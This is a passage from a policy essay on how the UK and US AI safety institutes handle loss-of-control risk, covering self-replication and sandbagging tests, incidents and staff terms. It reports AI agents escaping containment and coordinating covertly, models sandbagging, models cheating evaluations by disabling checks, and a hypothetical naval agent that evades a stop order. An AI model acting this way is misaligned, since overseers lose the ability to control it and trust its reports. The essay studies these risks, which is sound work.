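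The influence is probably still small in Britain, since Karner and colleagues did not list AISI among the bodies that check defence AI. In the United States, the taskforce makes the formal links closer, but its military members could be using the results to choose models for their own purposes, which is not the kind of influence a safety researcher would hope for.

Published findings can reach an army without any of these channels. In October, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reported on AISI's simulated repeats of the July incident. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly. Any officer planning to deploy an AI agent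 on a network can read this and ask how the supplier's model behaves.

The Ministry of Defence and the Pentagon could partly show whether officers act on the institutes' findings by publishing each year how many findings they received and how many led them to delay, restrict or modify a system. They could do this without naming the systems or revealing secrets.

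## Loss of control on the British and American agendas

An institute can warn a government only about dangers its scientists study. Britain kept loss of control on AISI's agenda after renaming the institute in 2025, and has since given the subject more attention. The American institute, CAISI, no longer lists loss of control among its published tasks, although its scientists still encounter it while testing other things.

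### AISI's research agenda

AISI published a research agenda on 6 May 2025, three months after a government press release announcing its new name omitted loss of control. According to *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), a summary by the technology trade association techUK, the agenda's three parts covered the most serious risks, better ways to evaluate models, and technical work on alignment and control. Control research looks for ways to stop an AI system from doing harm even if its makers have failed to align it.

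UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* lists cyber misuse, criminal misuse and "autonomous systems" among the risks. Work on autonomous systems, unlike work on misuse, covers what a model might do without anyone intending harm. AISI also kept some work on society, under the headings of societal resilience and human influence, so its agenda was broader than Peter Kyle's Munich speech had suggested.

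When it chooses subjects, the AI Security Institute considers whether a risk could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security. Because either is enough, a researcher who works on loss of control can justify her project without linking it to a hostile state. She still has to persuade her managers that the harm could be severe, which is difficult when most of the evidence comes from simulations.

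The AI Security Institute also has separate teams for the two kinds of danger. According to a post on its technical work, the Safeguards Analysis team handles misuse, and the Control and Alignment teams handle loss of control. This separation gives work on loss of control some protection, because outsiders would notice if ministers moved everyone to cybercrime and two teams disappeared, but not if the emphasis gradually changed within a single team.

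The alignment team works in an unusual way for a security body. It sketches the argument needed to show that a very capable system was safe, finds the steps nobody can yet support, and turns them into problems for specialists in fields such as theoretical computer science. Very little of this work needs secret information, and none of it helps anyone break into a network.

Even so, work on loss of control had fallen behind work on the other subjects. In a job advertisement that closed in March 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said that risk models for AI agents were "far less developed" than those for cybersecurity or for chemistry and biology. A risk model is a step-by-step account of how harm could come about. In a burglary, for example, a thief might find an open window, climb in, take the jewellery and sell it, and the householder could interrupt the sequence at any step. Experts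 still disagree about what the steps are for loss of control. AISI was hiring a new team to work them out and to find practical measures beyond alignment and control.

Capable AI agents are only a few years old, whereas police and intelligence agencies have studied criminals for a very long time, so the delay doesn't prove neglect. But AISI listed loss of control among its first four testing priorities in 2023, and more than two years later it was still setting up a team to describe the problem.

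### Tests of self-replication

AISI has published more on what models can do on their own than on what they tend to do. Its best-known test of this kind measures self-replication, a model's ability to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A model that can do this would be hard to shut down because its owner would have to find every copy.

In April 2025, shortly before the agenda came out, AISI released RepliBench, a benchmark that divides self-replication into four abilities: getting money and computing power, obtaining a copy of the model's own weights, starting the copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. AISI wrote 20 families of tasks to cover these abilities and tested five frontier models on them in controlled environments.

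The best of the five, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on 9 when AISI used only the hardest versions. The models did worst at passing identity checks and setting up lasting copies. AISI concluded that none of them was a credible threat yet, but that they were improving quickly.

These scores look more alarming than they are, because a model had ten attempts at each task and needed to succeed only once. If *p* is the chance of success in a single attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten is

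1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰.

This reaches 50% when *p* is about 7%, so a model that fails 14 times out of 15 can score 50%. Ten attempts are reasonable for a safety test, since a model that escaped could try again, but a real attempt would also need all four abilities to work in sequence. One failure, such as being unable to show a cloud company a passport, could end it.

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, showed higher results, with success on self-replication tests rising from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. According to the report's web version, its measure of autonomy combines three groups of tasks: skills that a model would need before it could do anything dangerous alone, simplified AI research, and simplified self-replication. AISI thought that an attempt at self-replication outside the laboratory was still unlikely to succeed. It had not seen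 any model try to copy itself without being told to.

The simplification matters because a task might give the model a working cloud account, when getting the account is the hard part. But the rise from 5% to 60% took only two years, and few safety measures outside AI have to keep up with such rapid change.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) reports on its home page that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI has not shown that self-replication follows the same pattern. If it does, a company that found the ability in its own model would have perhaps half a year before anyone could download a similar model.

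### Tests of models that underperform on purpose

All these results assume that a model does its best, but a model may also sandbag, which means deliberately performing worse in a test than it can. In the Trends Report, AISI found that some models could sandbag when told to, but it had not seen one do so on its own initiative.

AISI's researchers and outside colleagues then studied whether testers would notice a model underperforming. In an experiment published in December 2025, one team prepared five models, some trained to underperform under certain conditions. A second team had to work out which ones, and could study the models' answers, examine their internal activity, or train them further to see whether their scores jumped.

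The second team could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. Further training was the most useful method, and a single correct example was enough to restore a sandbagging model to full performance. But training sometimes improved the other models too, so although it was a good way to learn what a model could do, a jump in the score was poor evidence of sandbagging.

The experiment is limited because people had trained the models to underperform. A model that began underperforming on its own might be easier or harder to catch. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities is normally good news, but the result gives anyone who relies on AISI's evaluations for a decision, including an army, a reason to ask for a second score after some extra training.

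AISI extended this line of work when it investigated Mythos 5 after the July 2026 incident. It measured what the released model tended to do without instructions to misbehave, which is closer to what most people mean by loss of control. AISI published the results under its new name and mandate.

### The Alignment Project

AISI also funds outside researchers to do this work. In an answer to Parliament, a minister said that many experts take the possibility of losing control over advanced AI seriously. The minister said AISI had launched the Alignment Project, a fund of up to £15 million for basic research, because one of its priorities was tracking abilities that could help AI evade human control.

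*The Alignment Project by UK AISI*, the announcement on a forum for alignment researchers, lists Canada's AI safety institute, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic among the project's backers. My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme* adds Halcyon Futures, SafeAI and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds ambitious science. In February 2026 the government announced that OpenAI and Microsoft had joined the project and that its funding had grown to about £27 million. The first round of grants supported around 60 projects in eight countries, an average of well under half a million pounds each.

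The AI Security Institute asked grant applicants how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten "our collective security", even if they try to, and how to design systems that do not try. Control and alignment researchers were asking these questions long before Kyle's speech, and only the word "security" is new. A mathematician could therefore have applied by rewording the introduction to her proposal, without changing her research.

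Having many backers makes the fund harder for a minister to redirect, because the foreign and private contributors gave their money for alignment and could take it elsewhere. It also gives AISI another reason to stay friendly with companies whose models it has to evaluate, although Anthropic and OpenAI need alignment research as much as anyone.

In the House of Commons letter of 4 September 2026, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the science committee, objected to ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while planning to keep his public post. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what would stop him passing on commercially valuable information. Her complaint concerned ARIA as a whole, not the Alignment Project, but ARIA and Anthropic both contribute to the project.

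### The plans of October 2026

Onwurah's letter was mainly about the OpenAI agents that had hacked Hugging Face in July. They had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. She asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, which rules required companies to report such incidents and whether the rules were good enough.

Five weeks later the government announced its plans in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), which names "AI loss of control risk" and explains it as autonomous systems evading human oversight. The government said it would explore changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then before the House of Lords, to protect essential services such as hospitals and utilities from this and other AI risks.

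AISI and GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) would also study how to respond to an incident involving AI agents, and the government would look at how to identify and report near misses, in which something goes wrong but nobody is hurt. Aviation became much safer partly because pilots report near misses. AISI's own July incident would be a good first one to report.

In his speech that day Narayan told companies not to release a system whose risks they could not adequately control. He also thought it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer an attack like Australia's recent healthcare breach, according to *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* (Woollacott, 2026). An OpenAI agent had caused that breach. Narayan could cite it as an example, whereas Kyle, a year and a half earlier, had warned in general terms about risks from the models themselves as AI spread into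 critical infrastructure.

The plans only partly address the problem. The bill mostly regulates organisations that provide essential services, so a hospital might have to prepare for an agent that gets into its records, while the company whose agent escaped might have no duty under the bill. Reports could also come too late. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the bill requires organisations to report serious attacks within 24 hours, while the Cabinet Office expects an incident with AI agents to move faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. An agent could copy a hospital's patient files within a few hours, well before the report was due.

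The October announcement also used many tentative verbs, such as "explore" and "look at". Seven weeks later, a summary of the bill from Burnham's office listed tougher rules, fines and the reporting deadline, but nothing specific to loss of control. The idea may return as an amendment. For now, Britain has officially acknowledged the risk and asked AISI to work on it. This goes further than anything it had done in law before, but it is not yet a legal protection.

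The same press release said that by 12 October AISI's scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, after work with developers and the US government. In September Kelly had reported that Anthropic was declining, for the second time in a month, to submit a model to AISI. The Cabinet Office did not name the models under evaluation or explain what had changed.

### The directors' letter to Burnham

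In their letter of 29 November, AISI's directors told Burnham there was evidence that companies were already developing their next models faster by using AI to build them. They were highly uncertain how far this speed-up would go, and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement, which is called recursive self-improvement.

Their central judgment, in the passage Byrne quotes from Burnham's evidence to MPs, was that AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them". They thought this possible on the current course, but again said they were highly uncertain.

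The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, published alongside the letter, says that AI agents at the companies already write and run code, repair the computer systems researchers use, and carry out experiments. In some projects they also propose their own ideas. People still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The concern is a feedback loop in which more capable AI does more research, and that research produces more capable AI. If each generation arrives sooner than the last, testers have less time to measure what it can do and to build protections. If a model with an unnoticed fault writes most of the training material for the next one, the next model may inherit the fault, and fewer people will have been close enough to the work to see it. AISI adds that there are reasons progress could slow down as well as speed up.

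The letter's evidence included measurements. Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, reports that AISI had found the length of cyber tasks that AI could complete alone doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time was under five months, and the strongest models since then had improved faster still. If a model can handle a task of length *L* today, then after *t* months it can handle one of length

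*L* × 2^(*t*/*d*),

where *d* is the doubling time. With a doubling time of eight months, a limit of one hour becomes almost three hours after a year. With five months, it becomes more than five hours.

Longer tasks matter for control because they are harder for people to supervise. Somebody can read through ten minutes of an agent's work, but few will read a full day's, and an agent that goes wrong in the first hour may do a lot before anyone checks. But this measurement covers ability in one field. It does not show whether a model would resist correction, or how soon AI might do research without people.

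Burnham told MPs that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", a firmer claim than the directors had made in their letter, which twice emphasised their uncertainty. Politicians often drop caveats when they take up experts' warnings, and a prime minister who wants other governments to act will not open with confidence levels. AISI's own wording was at least published the same afternoon.

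The letter got an unusually strong response for scientific advice. Burnham announced a cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and a plan to seek an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", during Britain's G20 presidency. The first of his four principles was that AI should do what people want and that people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in, which is a fair description of alignment and control. He had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind two days earlier, so AISI was not his only source.

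Loss of control therefore remains on AISI's agenda for now, despite fears in 2025 that the institute would drop it. The subject has teams, grants, published tests and the prime minister's attention.

### What the American texts ask for

Biden's executive order of October 2023, which led to the American institute, came close to naming loss of control. It required companies to report on a class of powerful models, and its definition of that class included "the evasion of human control or oversight" through deception as one of the dangers. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and later instructions moved the subject elsewhere or left it out.

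| American text | Task closest to loss of control | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | Reports on powerful models, including ones that could evade human control | Companies, reporting to Commerce |
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Tests of models' ability to act on their own | US AI Safety Institute |
| Lutnick's statement, June 2025 | None named | – |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Research on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, with support from CAISI |
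| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | None; the tests cover cyber abilities | NSA, with other agencies |
| NSPM-11, June 2026 | Research on making systems controllable | Defence and intelligence agencies |

As the table shows, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick narrowed the institute's named risks to cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, all of which involve a person who wants to do harm. Separately, American policy moved research on control to the Pentagon's research agency and then to national-security agencies in general. A researcher who wants to work on control for the US government under an official instruction is now more likely to find funding in defence than at CAISI.

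Lutnick's wording left CAISI a little room to study loss of control, because he named the three dangers only as examples of "demonstrable risks". In June 2025 an official could have said that nobody had demonstrated an AI system breaking out of its limits. That answer no longer works after the summer of 2026, because by then agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had got into other companies' systems from environments meant to contain them (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks*). CAISI could now study such cases and claim to be following its instructions exactly.

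Members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent a repeat. But the public record shows no new task for CAISI on loss of control since then. The White House's secret testing framework, finished within days of the news, came from an order about cyber abilities. NIST's November workshop findings on AI incidents come closest to an official response, since they cover malfunctions as well as attacks.

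A cyber test is a partial substitute for a test of loss of control. An agent needs some hacking skill to break out of a well-built test environment, so a high score is a reason to build a stronger one. But the test does not measure whether the agent would try to break out. On the NSA's benchmark, a model that solved 90 of 100 hacking tasks would rank as more dangerous than one that solved 40, even if the first always stayed inside its limits and the second left through a connection left open by mistake because that was the quickest way to finish its job.

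### What CAISI's staff have published

CAISI's scientists have written about model behaviour, usually because it caused problems for their other work. In late 2024, before Trump took office, the institute and its British counterpart, AISI, tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The tests covered the models' cyber and biological abilities, and also their ability to develop software and AI, which later worried AISI's directors.

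In December 2025 two CAISI staff members described models cheating in its evaluations. They had used an AI tool to review records of earlier tests. In some hacking exercises, the models looked up the solutions on the internet. In others, they crashed a server by flooding it with traffic, although the task was to exploit a particular flaw. In programming tasks, some models found the fix in a newer version of the software or switched off the checks their code was supposed to pass.

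CAISI presented this as a measurement problem, which it is, because a model that finds the answers online gets a score that overstates its ability. But it is also evidence about how models behave. The imaginary researcher Anna worried about a model that deleted a check and reported success, and CAISI had found real models doing something very similar to deleting the check. CAISI mostly gave advice on designing better tests, whereas an institute with loss of control in its mandate might also have asked why the models did this and whether more capable models do it more often.

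A month later CAISI asked the public for comments on the security of AI agents. Most of its questions concerned attackers, such as people who hide instructions in a web page for an agent to read. But the notice also mentioned models that cause harm without being attacked or tampered with, because they exploit loopholes in their instructions or pursue the wrong objectives. This describes misalignment without using the word, so a CAISI scientist can raise the subject under the heading of agent security if she accepts that it will be one item on a longer list.

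Paul Christiano is the institute's best-known link to alignment research. He joined in 2024 as its head of AI safety, after years of work on how people could supervise systems more capable than themselves. In November 2026 he gave three days of talks and a long interview about the state of AI. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he predicted very rapid progress, thought AIs might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better.

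Many experts disagree with this forecast. Christiano spoke for himself, and CAISI is not publicly known to have issued a comparable warning. In the same month, AISI's directors expressed a far more cautious version of the concern in a letter to the prime minister, who read it to MPs. CAISI recruited one of the people best able to write such a letter, but its mandate does not require one, and the White House had reportedly told it to stop publishing test results.

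### Whether security is a good patron

One view is that the turn to security protects research on loss of control. Governments fund security even when budgets are tight, and a minister who would cut a programme on "AI ethics" will hesitate to cut one that the intelligence agencies value. The British record supports this fairly well. The Alignment Project uses the language of collective security and funds ordinary alignment research. AISI's funding has grown, and three governments have kept the institute. Burnham listened when a body that already advised him on threats warned about AI escaping control.

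The opposing view is that a security organisation will always prioritise threats from human adversaries. Officials can identify a criminal gang and its bank account, and they can count last month's attacks. Nobody knows how many times people have nearly lost control of an AI system, because near misses go unreported. Officials with one vacancy to fill will tend to give it to the team whose threat is in the news.

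Budgets give this view some support. According to EconoTimes' *UK Directs £415 Million in Listed AI Funding to Security Programs* (2026), two thirds of the £621 million itemised in the government's October plan went to four security programmes. A new centre for finding software vulnerabilities received £70 million and a "National Cyber Shield" £60 million. Together, these two received slightly more than the £120 million promised to AISI for all its work. The Alignment Project is small compared with these programmes, even after its enlargement.

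Burnham's evidence to MPs shows the same pull. He spoke soon after a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, and reported that the NCSC had heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He discussed hackers who use AI and AI that no one controls as though they were one subject. The attack made MPs listen, but if more attacks follow in the next few months, the money will probably go to stopping hackers rather than to preventing loss of control.

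Some spending on cyber defence helps against both escaped AI agents and foreign hackers, because they exploit the same software vulnerabilities. A hospital that patches its software keeps out both. But a company's own research agent already has permission to use the company's systems, so it can hide a fault from its supervisors without breaking in anywhere. More spending on cyber defence won't reveal that fault, and finding it depends on alignment and control teams.

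The American case suggests that a security mandate alone is not enough to keep loss of control on the agenda. CAISI turned to security at almost the same time as AISI, but dropped loss of control from its list. In Britain, by contrast, AISI already had scientists working on the subject, Kyle included it in a letter to Parliament within days of the press release that omitted it, and outside funders joined in. The protective view is therefore right about Britain so far, but these people and arrangements protected the work as much as the word "security" did. A future minister could interpret that word differently, as Lutnick did.

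AISI could give a rough indication of its direction by publishing each year how many of its technical staff work on misuse and how many on loss of control. The figures would not help an attacker, and a researcher could see from them whether she was joining a growing team.

### Loss of control in military systems

Neither institute is publicly known to study loss of control in military systems. AISI's agenda concerns general models, and the October plans mention hospitals and utilities but not the armed forces. In the United States, Trump has ordered national-security agencies to make their systems controllable but has not publicly given CAISI a role in this. Either institute could be doing such research in secret.

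General tests are still of some use to the military, since it may buy the same models as everyone else. Suppose a navy uses an AI agent to order spare parts and tells it to keep a frigate ready for sea. An officer notices that the agent is ordering far too many engine filters and tells it to stop. The agent reasons that stopping would leave the ship unready, and keeps ordering through a second account. AISI might already have found in general tests that the model tends to put its task ahead of an instruction to stop, which would have been useful for the navy to know.

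Other parts of the problem arise only at sea. The satellite link may be down for hours, leaving the agent without instructions. An enemy may send false instructions, so an agent that obeys every order to stop is also a weakness. The crew may be too busy to read the agent's messages. A tester who has never seen the ship's systems would miss many of these problems. A safety researcher who avoids military work would not want to see those systems.

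AISI and the Ministry of Defence could divide the work. AISI could write a test of whether an agent stops when a legitimate user tells it to, try it on commercial models and publish it, as it published RepliBench. The Ministry could then add a broken communications link and forged orders to the test, and have its own staff run it on military systems. This way, AISI's scientists could help keep a military ship under human control without learning its purpose.

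## What work researchers can do there, and on what terms

In November 2026, AISI's *Careers* page listed no open technical roles, only a vacancy for an engineer to run the institute's office technology. More posts will probably follow, because a month earlier the Treasury had promised AISI another £120 million. Besides taking staff jobs, researchers can come on loan from another employer, win a grant, or work with CAISI as guests or through a non-profit. These routes differ most in what a researcher may publish and in what happens if she objects to a task.

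### Jobs at AISI

Most salary offers are between £65,000 and £145,000, according to AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a standing invitation to people whose ideas for controlling future AI agents don't fit its current agenda. Much of this is a "technical allowance" on top of ordinary civil-service pay. Someone on £85,000 gets a base salary of £47,355 and the rest as allowance, and the government's pension contribution of almost 29% applies only to the base. The top of the range, about $195,000, is far less than the leading AI companies pay senior researchers.

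AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical posts and will sponsor visas. Non-technical staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules, for example by holding Commonwealth citizenship or permission to stay in Britain indefinitely. Vetting depends on the job:

| Post | Clearance | Usual time living in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Model transparency, 2026 | Basic check; eligibility for a counter-terrorist check strongly preferred | 2 years for the counter-terrorist check |
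| Strategic awareness, 2025 | Security Clearance, and willingness to undergo Developed Vetting | 2 years, or 10 for Developed Vetting |
| Chemistry and biology, 2025 | Developed Vetting | 10 years |

AISI's *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* advertisement, which closed in June 2026, sought people to study models that notice they are being tested or hide their reasoning, which is close to what many alignment researchers already do. The hiring team shares its findings with AI companies, British officials, allied governments and the public. AISI's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness* and *Research Scientist*, the latter for a chemistry and biology post, asked much more of applicants. Whoever took the chemistry and biology post would lose it if they lost their clearance, and AISI limited which nationalities could apply.

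An applicant can judge roughly how much secret material a job involves from the clearance listed in the advertisement. The clearance is a less reliable guide to who will receive her results, because results shared with "allied governments" could reach their armies. The standing invitation also mentions possible roles in "a related government team", so anyone avoiding military work should ask which team before accepting an interview.

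AISI takes people on secondment (on loan from another employer), but it mentions this in its job advertisements mainly to warn that benefits may differ. A secondee usually stays on her old employer's payroll. The two employers then have to agree on who owns her code and what she may publish when she goes back. If she comes from an AI company, they also have to agree on whether she may test a competitor's model.

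### Publishing, refusing and leaving

AISI offers its staff "opportunities to publish", which is weaker than a right to publish. The Crown owns the copyright in what civil servants write as part of their jobs, and they need official permission to release it. AISI has given that permission fairly often, including for its unflattering study of Mythos 5.

Staff must also follow the Civil Service Code. Its requirements of honesty and objectivity would support a scientist who refused to change a test result. However, it also forbids staff from disclosing official information without authority, even after they leave. The Official Secrets Act makes it a crime for current and former staff to make some damaging disclosures about defence and intelligence.

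The code gives little help to a civil servant who objects to a lawful task. If she thinks an instruction breaks the code, she can complain to her managers and then to the independent Civil Service Commission. If that doesn't resolve the matter, she has to carry out the instruction or resign. Suppose AISI's managers told Anna, the imaginary tester, to adjust a model for a drone unit. The code has no exemption for conscience, so she would need them to agree to give the job to someone else. She would also have no right to learn what the unit did with the model.

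Former staff speak in public. Geoffrey Irving reviewed his time at AISI under his own name, although he could not describe many of the policy decisions he said its research had shaped. The careers page still carries praise from him and from Yarin Gal, a former research director, who wrote that AISI is "where true impact can be made". Recruiters choose such quotations, so they are poor evidence of what working there is like. Heidy Khlaaf's case is more informative because she worked with AISI's predecessor as a contractor and later became one of the institute's sharpest critics. Having worked with the institute therefore does not prevent someone from attacking its policy.

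The two former officials who told the Associated Press about CAISI's informal channel to the White House spoke anonymously, so readers cannot judge how directly they knew about it.

### Routes into CAISI

In its December 2025 notice, NIST offered three ways to work with CAISI: federal jobs, guest research and collaboration through non-profits. It asked people to register their interest instead of listing vacancies. CAISI wanted engineers, AI scientists, biologists, and experts in cybersecurity and measurement for its offices in San Francisco and Washington. Their work could include attacking AI agents to find weaknesses, testing how well models design molecules, or calculating how far to trust a test score. The notice included no salaries, nationality rules, clearance requirements or publication terms.

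Under general federal rules, most federal jobs go to American citizens, and the government very rarely clears anyone else to see secrets. Ordinary federal salary scales stop at a little under $200,000, close to AISI's maximum. In *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, Mahmood (2026) argues that pay caps, slow hiring and divestment rules make the government uncompetitive with industry. Divestment rules require employees to sell investments that conflict with their jobs, so an engineer whose company has paid her partly in shares may have to sell them before she can test its models. Mahmood wants Congress to create a special hiring authority for highly qualified AI experts.

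Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, American agencies can also borrow staff from universities, state governments and some non-profits, but not from ordinary companies. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* found that this route and temporary appointments for experts and consultants could in principle bring in outsiders, but not at the speed and scale an AI crisis would demand.

For a guest researcher or a non-profit, the individual agreement with NIST would decide who owns the results and who may publish them. Scale AI released DualChem, a chemistry test, four months after CAISI's own reports were reportedly halted, which suggests that partners can have more freedom to publish than CAISI's staff.

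The White House removed Collin Burns after four days as head of CAISI, which made joining it riskier for people from AI companies. A recruit may give up a much larger salary, sell her shares and move house before her first day. Nobody can know how many people the removal deterred from applying, but the effect is probably greatest on candidates for senior posts and on people from Anthropic. A junior scientist is less likely to attract the White House's attention, but she would usually have a probationary period of one or two years, during which her managers could dismiss her fairly easily.

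Working with a military agency may even have been easier for some of these people. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), the NSA has an arrangement with Anthropic under which cleared AI specialists help evaluate commercial models and make them more secure. That was in June, two months after the White House removed Burns, who came from Anthropic.

### The Strategic Reserve and other direct routes

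In NSPM-11, his June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, Trump ordered a new way for outside experts to work with the government. He gave the Office of Personnel Management, the government's civilian personnel agency, 120 days to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve. Its members are to be "non-governmental AI talent" who help federal agencies "as needed" with national-security problems involving AI. A professor or a company engineer could presumably join, but a serving CAISI employee could not. The office must work with the homeland security department and consult the defence, energy and intelligence chiefs, but Trump did not tell it to consult the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

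Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI* interprets the Reserve as surge capacity, because the government cannot permanently employ everyone it would need in a crisis. LawAI had proposed a similar corps of experts who already hold clearances. If AI agents shut down the networks of 40 hospitals on a Friday night, officials could call in cleared specialists on Saturday, whereas vetting new ones might take months. But members would have to accept lifelong secrecy duties in advance, even though a crisis might never come.

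The 120 days ended on 3 October, and by early December the Reserve had no publicly known members. The personnel office may still have met the deadline, which only required it to begin work. Small Wars Journal calls the idea "novel and untested" and lists the time needed for clearances among its practical problems.

Trump's memorandum also leaves out the terms that matter most to a safety researcher: who would own a member's work, whether she could publish it, and whether she could refuse an assignment. A member who could refuse would have more control than most CAISI staff, and might help the hospitals but decline a request about targeting. Without that right, she might find that a civilian personnel office had sent her to the NSA.

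Other schemes have already recruited people. Robles (2026), in *Kupor teases department-specific Tech Force tracks*, reported that the US Tech Force, a two-year programme for engineers across the government, had taken on about 500 people by mid-November. Graham (2026), in *Pentagon launches ‘War Force’ initiative to onboard tech talent*, reported that the Pentagon recruits through its own branch of the programme, War Force, which it launched in June.

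Detachment 201, an Army Reserve unit for technology executives, is even more direct, because its members become soldiers. Stan (2026) reports in *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* that executives from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill joined after the chief technology officers of Palantir and Meta. Ethics watchdogs have asked about conflicts of interest, with good reason, since Palantir sells software to the army. A researcher who is comfortable with military work therefore has several ways to do it and doesn't need to wait for the Reserve.

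### An academic with an AISI grant

AISI's largest scheme for outsiders, the Alignment Project, funds university and non-profit research on alignment and control. Grants run from £50,000 to £1 million, and researchers of any nationality could apply from abroad, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). AISI usually pairs independent researchers with an organisation that manages the money. Applications have closed. AISI's *The Alignment Project* page says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, but that AISI expects to offer other academic grants.

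Imagine that Ruth, a computer scientist at a British university, wins £200,000 for a six-month project to help people supervise an AI agent whose work is too long to read. Her method selects random steps for a person to inspect. If 5% of the steps are faulty, inspecting 60 random steps will reveal at least one fault about 95% of the time. The grant pays for the difficult part, which is making this work when the agent tries to hide its faults.

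Ruth needs no security clearance and sees no secrets. Her university signs the standard agreement published by DSIT, AISI's former department. The university owns the results, but the government gets an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use them "for the purpose of supporting other projects". The government can pass that licence on to anyone, and the agreement makes no exception for defence. Other backers of the project may use different terms.

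The government may also give Ruth's confidential information to any department that needs it, if the department promises to keep it confidential. Nobody has to tell her, so Dstl, the defence ministry's laboratory, could adapt her unpublished code to supervise a drone's planning software without her finding out. AISI told applicants that work focused on "national security and defence" was acceptable, so she could not claim that it had hidden the possibility.

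The licence matters less because Ruth wants to publish. Once her paper is out, any army can read it, and the licence adds only the code and notes she kept back. She could prevent military use only by keeping the method secret, which would also keep it from hospitals and AI companies.

The agreement has no clause requiring approval for an academic paper, and it allows research grants to pay for publishing results. But AISI told applicants that it would decide any restrictions on publication case by case, and that they should check with their funder before releasing results. It also said the agreement was typically not negotiable. Ruth should therefore get a written answer about her paper before her university signs.

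Ruth might also worry about criticising the government, because DSIT can stop the grant and demand the money back if any employee of the university "brings the Authority into disrepute". A newspaper article by her about AISI's links with Dstl ought not to count, but the agreement does not define the phrase, and a cautious university might ask her to wait until the project ends. The clause may have changed since the example agreement was published, as a drafter asks in a comment beside the list of grounds for stopping a grant whether something needs changing. She can, however, give evidence to a parliamentary committee and charge the cost to the grant.

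Ruth is in a stronger position than a civil servant if she objects to a task. DSIT can change the project's scope with reasonable written notice. If it asked her to try the method on targeting software, her university could end the agreement with 30 working days' notice (about six weeks). She would keep her job, although a research assistant paid from the grant might not. The government would keep its licence to whatever she had already produced.

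In return for this freedom, Ruth gives up most of her direct influence. Her main link to officials is her research sponsor at AISI, whom she will typically speak to monthly. The sponsor could show the method to colleagues who test unreleased models, and those colleagues could take it to ministers. But the grant comes with money, advice and computing time, not guaranteed access to those models or a place in the briefings. If AISI loses interest, she can publish the paper and hope that someone else uses it.

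### A cleared evaluator at CAISI

Priya, the imaginary chemist at CAISI, is in almost the opposite position. Suppose she is an American citizen with a security clearance. She tests an unreleased model in a secure building, using questions that draw on secrets from the Energy Department's laboratories.

American copyright law does not protect work that federal employees produce on the job, so Priya has no copyright she could use to keep the Pentagon from using her work. To publish, she needs approval from NIST and perhaps from the Commerce Department above it. If her results contain classified information, the agency that classified it must also approve. The company that supplied the model can also invoke its confidentiality agreement. Even if they all agree, the White House's reported halt on publishing evaluations might still stop her.

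Federal law protects an employee who refuses an order that would require her to break the law. It would protect Priya if she refused to help make a nerve agent for use in war, but not if she refused to test whether a model can design better explosives for ordinary shells, because the army may lawfully make those. She could ask for different work, and a sensible manager would probably agree, since a reluctant tester is not much use. If her manager refused, she would have to run the test or resign.

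Priya's clearance does not entitle her to know what happens to her results. Officials share secrets only with people who need them for their own work, and the CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, could decide that she does not. But she sits in taskforce meetings with CDAO staff, so she might hear that a munitions laboratory had asked for her file. Ruth would probably never hear of a similar request.

If Priya resigned over it, she could not explain why in public, because her secrecy agreement lasts for life. She could report wrongdoing to an inspector general or to members of Congress through secure channels, but they might not be interested in a lawful use that she found objectionable. Ruth is unlikely to know of any military uses of her work, but she could speak freely about any she learned of.

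In return, Priya gets speed and access. Her warning about a nerve agent could reach the company and other officials within days, whereas Ruth's paper might take a year to change what anyone does. Priya's warning also rests on secret knowledge that an outside academic could not use. For a danger like this, the extra influence could save many lives, and some researchers who dislike military work would reasonably accept the terms.

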